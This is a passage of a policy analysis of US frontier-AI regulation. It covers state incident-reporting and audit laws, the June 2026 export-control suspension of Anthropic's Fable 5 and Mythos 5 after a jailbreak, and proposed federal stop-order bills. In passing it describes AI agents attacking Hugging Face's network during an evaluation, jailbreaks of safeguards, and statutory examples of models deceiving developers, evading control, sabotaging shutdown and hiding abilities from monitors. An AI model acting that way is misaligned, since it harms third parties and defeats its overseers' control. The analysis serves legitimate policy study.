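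After release, the developer must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion apparently injured nobody and happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not require a report. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries might have covered the agents involved in the intrusion.

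Definitions like these are hard to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting critical cyber incidents, but four years later the term still had no settled definition, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan adds that incident reporting largely misses models with published weights, which their developers cannot monitor.

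Employees may know about dangers that do not appear in any report. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to deal with safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation. If an employee shows in court that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

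### Three state laws compared

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy much of the wording of California's law but differ from it on deadlines, penalties and audits.

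| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | Same thresholds |
| Safety framework | The developer publishes it, follows it and reviews it every year | Same | Same, from 1 January 2028 |
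| Report on a new model | At or before release | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use | A summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the other schedule | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
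| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | None | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, apart from the framework and audits |

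Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers release their models nationwide. Industry lobbyists had urged Illinois lawmakers to aim for such a standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Other lawyers call the three states' laws a patchwork. In practice, a developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours.

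A large developer may not develop, release or run a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing the statement of owners and contacts. The statement contains names and addresses rather than test results. Although this requirement resembles a licence, neither act lets officials reject an accurate statement because they think the model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

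The larger penalties are also small for these companies. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Under these acts, it would owe a penalty for a missing report or a broken promise, but not for releasing a dangerous model after following its own framework.

### How auditors are chosen, paid and held to account

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including following its own framework. An auditor of the disputed model's developer would therefore check whether the company ran the tests it had promised. The auditor would not have to repeat the attack on the replica, and could approve a developer that had followed a weak framework. The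 model might also have been on sale for months before the annual audit.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the findings, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Khan estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor that offended one could lose about a fifth of its potential clients. The usual remedies are to rotate auditors or have someone independent select them. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. A legislature could use a similar charge to pay auditors and let the regulator assign them.

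An auditor also needs to see enough material to check the developer's work. Illinois grants auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But to protect trade secrets and security, the developer may insist that auditors read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for model weights, which a hostile government might want to steal, but applying them to the logs of the 20 attempts on the replica could stop an auditor from checking the developer's analysis properly.

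The state sees less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act does exempt any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. Giving the regulator a confidential copy of every report would let it check whether the developer had used the redactions to hide unfavorable findings.

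The standards the auditor should apply are also unclear. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Khan observes that common standards for auditing frontier AI do not yet exist. Until they do, two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Illinois sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless report. The developer could sue for bad work under ordinary law, but clients seldom complain that a report was too favourable. Losing permission to work as an auditor is a more credible threat than having to pay for any harm that followed. A small firm could never cover the cost of a $100 billion blackout, and such liability might drive good firms out of the market.

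California took a step towards this in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. The trade news site CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

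An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a commission to write standards for auditors, with procedures to suspend or end their registration, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A voluntary scheme can still help careful developers prove their claims to customers, but a developer that expects a poor assessment can decline to be assessed.

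Even a well-designed scheme needs enough competent auditors. According to the same committee's analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final act contains no such requirement. ARI, an American policy group, argues that the government should do the work first because auditors are scarce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, its paper, proposes gradually transferring the work to government-approved private firms if a healthy market develops.

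Khan also thinks Congress should consider government assessors, since private ones are most useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. Government assessors would not depend on developers for fees and could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But the government would need to hire experts who can earn much more at the companies and may hope to return to them. Both kinds of assessor would need conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before moving between assessment and developer jobs.

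### OpenAI's federal proposal

In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would build on the three state acts and override state laws on the same risks. Its main addition is a requirement that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

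Khan goes through the plan provision by provision and finds that the compulsory test is closer to advice. If CAISI confirmed that the disputed model could attack power companies, the developer could publish the finding, disagree with it and release the model the same day. Khan considers disclosure beforehand combined with liability afterwards workable for most risks. The combination is weakest for catastrophes, because paying damages does not undo a disaster.

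The plan also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI lacks the staff or equipment to finish the evaluation by a deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each evaluation occupies a team for six weeks. Three teams could finish eight evaluations each, so six of the 30 models could be released untested. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was overloaded.

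A deadline protects developers from an agency blocking a release by delaying, but Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes. Allowing the agency one extension of fixed length, with written reasons, would guard against both delay and release without a test. It would hold back a model for a few weeks, restricting developers slightly more than OpenAI proposes.

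Congress could override the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests and train enough assessors. Khan warns that the country could therefore lose working state laws before the federal system is ready. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI can carry out the evaluations.

### Promises made in September 2026

Companies can also accept scrutiny without a law. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP, the accord left open future regulation but focused on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord gives the government no way to penalise a company that hires a lenient auditor or none at all.

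Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could notice problems during training that an annual auditor would miss. But they would depend heavily on their host, because a company that invites them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

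The pledges are separate from the scrutiny that has already taken place. By the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release, and METR had published its investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These examinations show that developers can let outsiders study sensitive systems and report unwelcome findings. But each covered one model or incident, and neither provided continuous access. Before a regulator relies on embedded evaluators, it should know who they are, when they started, what they can see and whether they can publish without the company's consent.

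ARI claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, which is some reason for caution about voluntary promises. The state laws partly address this by requiring a large developer to comply with its published framework and explain any material change, but they do not stop it from replacing a strict framework with a weaker one.

### Whether evidence without a veto is enough

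The best argument for this form of regulation is the one Casper and colleagues made for registration, that imposing it unnecessarily does little harm. If the evaluator was wrong about the disputed model, the developer lost some time to paperwork, but the hospitals still received the model on schedule. Suppose the duties cost $5 million and avert only 1% of the expected harm from a $100 billion blackout, perhaps because some power companies read the report and repair their networks. The duties are then worth their cost if the probability of the blackout is above 0.5%.

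These duties may still achieve far less than a restriction would. If the probability is 5%, they save $50 million on average, while limiting the model to vetted firms saved $2 billion in the earlier illustration. Their low cost is a reason to adopt them widely, but does not show that they are enough for a model known to be dangerous.

Disclosure also produces evidence for later decisions. California must publish its first summary of reported incidents by 1 January 2027 and review its definitions of frontier models and developers every year. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out names, so they may show legislators how often incidents occur but not which company needs closer supervision. They could also contain very few incidents if the definitions exclude events like the Hugging Face intrusion.

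ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. A company can describe a serious danger accurately, explain why it accepts the risk and then release the model. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. If so, the public may get less useful information as the dangers grow.

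Supporters of disclosure can reply that publicity itself puts pressure on developers. Customers may refuse a model with a bad report, insurers may charge more to cover it, and victims of a later attack could use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. This pressure can work well when a company hosts its model and has time to respond. It is much weaker when the company publishes the weights, or when the harm could happen within days of release.

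A legislature that does not want to give anyone a veto could at least require the transparency report several weeks before release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but power companies would have time to protect themselves, and anyone with legal authority to intervene could do so before the model was available.

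## Stopping a model in an emergency: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government stopped two Anthropic models that customers were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Congress had never passed a law for stopping an AI model, so officials used export controls, which limit the goods and technologies companies may send abroad. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that the government had never before used these controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

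### The order and its withdrawal

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models it covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

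Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government of Fable's release several times and that officials had not objected.

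Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models.

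At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would have to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, or face civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US citizens could still use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

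On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew all the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

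### Two accounts of the jailbreak

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks gave the government's side, writing that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then acted "reluctantly". He found it hard to see how the flaw could be minor when Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon. Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

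In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow, saying the jailbreak had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do the same.

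The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had actually let its user do. Officials seem to have worried about the capabilities the safeguards were blocking, because a wider jailbreak might let anyone use Fable 5 as though it were Mythos 5. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached that level. Officials could therefore accept Anthropic's test results and still be alarmed.

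The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak could do. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, although Anthropic had shown her the report. Officials published no tests contradicting that account while the controls were in force.

The likelihood of a wider jailbreak is harder to judge. Anthropic reported that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Amazon found its narrower gap within two days of release, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Nolan also relays a report that officials suspected a group linked to China of having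 already used Amazon's method, which, if true, would have been the best reason for haste. Nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said that officials never raised it with the company.

Whether Anthropic refused to act depends on what officials asked for. Amodei may well have rejected a demand to withdraw the model because he thought the flaw trivial. The company did later train a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

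### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

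The department relied on the concept of a deemed export to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian engineer read restricted chip designs in Texas counts as an export to India.

It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received any technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things that the government might be controlling:

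- The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But they never leave the servers when a customer uses a hosted model, so this theory would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some who might be needed to repair the flaw.
- The model's answers might count if they contained information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. To ban all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.
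- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the rules, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap here, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can acquire the technology indirectly by training its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, which Anthropic has itself complained about. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from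 it.

The provisions Lutnick cited were also a poor match for such a broad order. One concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and does not seem to justify cutting off a Canadian programmer. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's authority was plausible on its face. After the letter's release, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

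No court settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government in Washington. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary ruling against its enforcement. The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

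Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It had the most to lose from the order, but it also had strong reasons not to challenge it. It was negotiating with the department that could restore its products, and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Suing would have put the negotiations and the share sale at risk.

### How the order compares with a fair procedure

**Notice.** Anthropic had already learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, but it had only hours to respond to the threat of an order. Its executives argued their case by telephone, though the company says they did not know what danger the officials had in mind.

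The lack of written reasons matters more than usual because there were several possible motives for the order. Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, though a source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut the firm off when asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, and access to Mythos was restored first, to a list of American organisations. This sequence fits a worry about who had Mythos at least as well as one about the jailbreak.

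Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had to infer from Amazon's report what the order was about.

**Standard.** Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one, because every model's safeguards have such gaps. Officials could have answered that they held models as capable as Mythos to a stricter rule, but they published no rule, so other developers could not tell what would bring the same treatment. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible.

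The order's scope was both too wide and too narrow. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but British hospitals could not. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The order therefore interrupted independent testing that might have shown whether it was necessary.

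**Deadline.** The restriction lasted 18 days, far less than the 90 days the Supreme Court accepted for a suspended banker. But the banker had a statutory right to a decision within those 90 days, while Anthropic had to rely on Lutnick choosing to lift the restriction.

**Review.** The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the application went to the same department. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, including who could restore access and what criteria that person would use. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

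Only Anthropic received such a letter, which raises a question of equal treatment. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June order, but Sacks denied any connection between it and the earlier dispute. Mythos's greater ability would be a legitimate reason to treat it differently if tests that outsiders could examine confirmed the difference.

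Litigation over the Pentagon's label suggests that judges might have disagreed about the June order too. A California judge seemed unconvinced that the label was based on a credible threat rather than retaliation, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. But a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The military has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from selling to everyone else, so the ruling offers only limited support for the export order.

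### Whether speed and secrecy were justified

The government has a serious defence. Officials learned on a Thursday night that a major technology company had breached the safeguards on a model whose own developer had called its unrestricted version too dangerous for general release. Five other companies were also worried. If attackers had the method, they could use it over the weekend, and no hearing could undo the damage. Publishing an explanation might have led more people to the method. The order destroyed nothing, and the models could be restored at any time. The Supreme Court has also allowed officials to act first in emergencies and hold the hearing afterwards.

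This justifies acting on the Friday night better than it justifies the two weeks that followed. If, to use invented figures, leaving Fable 5 online would cause an expected loss of $30 million a day and shutting it down costs customers $10 million a day, the shutdown is worthwhile. But if tests then show that attackers could do 90% as much with other models, the shutdown prevents only $3 million in losses a day, and every further day costs $7 million more than it saves. Anthropic had already compared Fable with GPT-5.5 when it published its statement on 12 June. The government did not have to trust that comparison, but its own experts could probably have repeated it within days.

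Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the original safeguards that strong, the department's own evaluators had cast doubt on the need for the order, and officials should at least have explained why they disagreed.

The government withheld more than it had good reason to keep secret. It was sensible to hide the technique from the public, but not from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report and needed the details to repair the flaw. Officials could also have published the order's legal basis, the standard they applied and the conditions for lifting it without helping an attacker. If they had intelligence about a Chinese group, a lawyer with security clearance could have seen it on Anthropic's behalf.

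### OpenAI's delayed release and licensing without a statute

The order soon affected OpenAI too, although OpenAI had not received one. The company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. On 26 June, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

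In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June executive order had called for, but it declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. It warns that a president could secretly let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

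For Anthropic, the charge was literally true while the order lasted, because Lutnick's letter demanded a licence. According to CNA, he later wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI's case is less clear. It received a request and could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen its main rival lose two products. An official had also told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. A developer of such a model would take a large risk by treating the process as optional.

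The White House can reply that it never broke the executive order. The disclaimer in section 3(c) rules out licensing only under that section, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), had read the disclaimer as reinforcing a voluntary approach. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer, because the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

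The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 was short, and would be a small burden if officials used the time to test the model. The informality of the request is a bigger problem. An ordinary licence applicant knows the criteria, can demand a decision and can appeal against a refusal. A developer that complies with a private request has none of these protections, and because the delay is formally voluntary, there may be no order for a court to review.

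### What a sound emergency order would contain

Several bills introduced since June would create a statutory power to stop a model. Whatever the legal source of that power, a sound emergency order would contain:

- the legal authority for the order, the name of the official responsible, and a description of the harm that explains why it could happen before a hearing
- the test records, which the developer should get the same day, with a summary of anything secret and access to the rest for a security-cleared lawyer and engineer
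- an instruction to an independent evaluator to compare the model with others already available, and to report within three days
- the narrowest measure likely to work, with exceptions for safety testers and for organisations that use the model to defend essential services
- an explanation of why it does not cover other models with similar abilities
- the conditions that the developer must meet to have the order lifted, limited to the danger that prompted it
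- an expiry date no more than seven days away, which only a judge can extend after hearing both sides
- a public version that leaves out the technique

On 12 June, such an order might have required Anthropic to make Fable 5 refuse all cybersecurity work and pass those requests to an older model, as the company's new filter now does with requests it blocks. If officials had reason to think that a jailbreak would get around this restriction too, they could have suspended Fable 5 for a week and left Mythos 5 with the American organisations already using it. The evaluator could have repeated Anthropic's comparison by the following Monday. If the other models had failed where Fable 5 succeeded, the government would have had good evidence for an extension. If they had matched Fable 5 and officials had no other evidence to show a judge, the suspension would have ended by 19 June, 11 days before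 Lutnick lifted the controls.

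## Writing a legal power to stop a model

Congress could pass a law that allows stop orders in emergencies like the one in June 2026 but still lets developers release models without permission. The Institute for Law & AI argued that the order against Anthropic made federal legislation urgent, whether or not the order was wise.

Four American proposals would create a power of this kind:

- the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026
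- the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the same month
- a Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which would also place a duty of care on developers
- a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026

The European Union already has such a power under its AI Act.

### How much danger is enough

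The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their developers earn, so the power could reach the disputed model before release. The harm threshold is the same as in California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

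- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The rule on weapons closes a gap in SB 53, which might not cover a blackout if a criminal supervised the model throughout. The rule also turns one of the developer's objections into a possible legal defence. If attackers can get equally good help from tools already on the market, the developer can argue that the model offers only what is already publicly available.

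According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures but lists fewer causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. It omits chemical and nuclear weapons. It also omits automated research, which Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had named in June as one of four dangers to regulate, because it could accelerate the other three.

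The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets much lower figures, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. A system's unintended conduct counts as a covered incident if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other covered incidents involve no injury, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

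Requiring an official to point to an event makes arbitrary orders less likely, but it gives up most of the benefit of acting beforehand. It also leaves unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have justified an order. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking part in a structured test, and the government could have replied that an attack on another company's network is not part of any controlled test.

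The Senate negotiators have not published the bill's text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block some models it judged unsafe. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should hold or who should run the safety tests. A duty of care could also help victims sue. But "unsafe" is too vague a standard for a stop order unless the final text defines it.

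High thresholds protect developers from orders over minor flaws, but they can miss large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. If criminals used one model in 1,000 separate attacks that each cost $5 million, the damage would reach $5 billion without any single incident coming near $1 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, raises the related objection that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, yet the government could stop a model only over a much larger danger. Part of this gap is reasonable, since a report burdens a developer far less than a suspension does. But a bill could fill the rest with intermediate measures, such as suspending only the kind of test in which the agents escaped.

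### Whether the danger must be imminent

An official who must show imminent danger has to explain what could happen soon, and others can check that explanation. In June, Lutnick would have had to explain how a jailbreak that revealed a few known software flaws could soon lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He would have had to rely on any intelligence that made this plausible, and would have struggled to meet the requirement if his only reason was dislike of the company.

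Requiring harm to be imminent can also exclude slow catastrophes. Suppose a group needs 18 months to make a biological weapon and a model can help only in the first three months. The attack is more than a year away while the group still needs the model, so stopping the model once the attack is imminent achieves nothing. Uncertain dangers pose a similar problem. If a model speeds up AI research in a way that might eventually leave people unable to control the results, nobody can say whether the harm is two years away or twenty, or whether it will happen at all.

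How serious this problem is for the FRONTIER Act depends on how courts would read its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the harm can come much later. A model on sale that could help make a biological weapon would present a risk today. This reading covers slow catastrophes, but the word "imminent" then adds little, because almost any dangerous model in use presents a risk today. A court might instead require the harm itself to be near. Two judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same facts, so Congress should say which reading it wants.

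A better test would be whether people could lose the chance to prevent the harm before an ordinary hearing ended. This adapts the mining law in *Hodel*, which let inspectors act if a danger could cause harm before anyone could correct it. Publishing a dangerous model's weights tomorrow would meet the test even if the first attack were a year away, because nobody can recall published weights. A hosted model that might cause harm in two years would usually not meet it.

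The government would still need a way to deal with that hosted model. Imminence is a good reason to act before a hearing, but serious dangers that are further off also need a response. If the harm is 18 months away, there is time to hold a full hearing and require strong evidence. A statute could therefore have an emergency procedure for imminent dangers and an ordinary procedure for other serious dangers.

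Under one option in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could seek to restrict models if a risk assessment or independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use. The framework mentioned imminence only as grounds for temporary measures or a faster lawsuit. The October draft, as CNA describes it, would allow the government to block a model only if the risk was imminent.

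The FRONTIER Act contains a partial substitute for an ordinary procedure. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks, and the Attorney General could ask a court to make a developer comply with its own framework. The court would not have to find imminent danger, but this substitute works only if the framework contains a suitable limit.

### Who can ask, who decides and on what evidence

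The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without waiting for a request. It would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire licensed evaluators. An evaluator hired under this requirement would have to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator examining a smaller developer's model could still warn the Secretary but would not have to.

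Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour deadline, but only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at Commerce's request. The draft would forbid every other department and official from suspending development, release or internal use.

An official can act faster than a court and can keep technical staff who follow the models from month to month. A judge who has never seen a model tested may struggle to decide whether a replica of a power company resembles a real one. But the official who investigates a danger has a motive to find it real, and a president can dismiss a Secretary of Commerce for refusing to act against an unpopular company. Federal judges can also issue temporary orders within hours when the need is clear, which reduces the official's advantage in speed.

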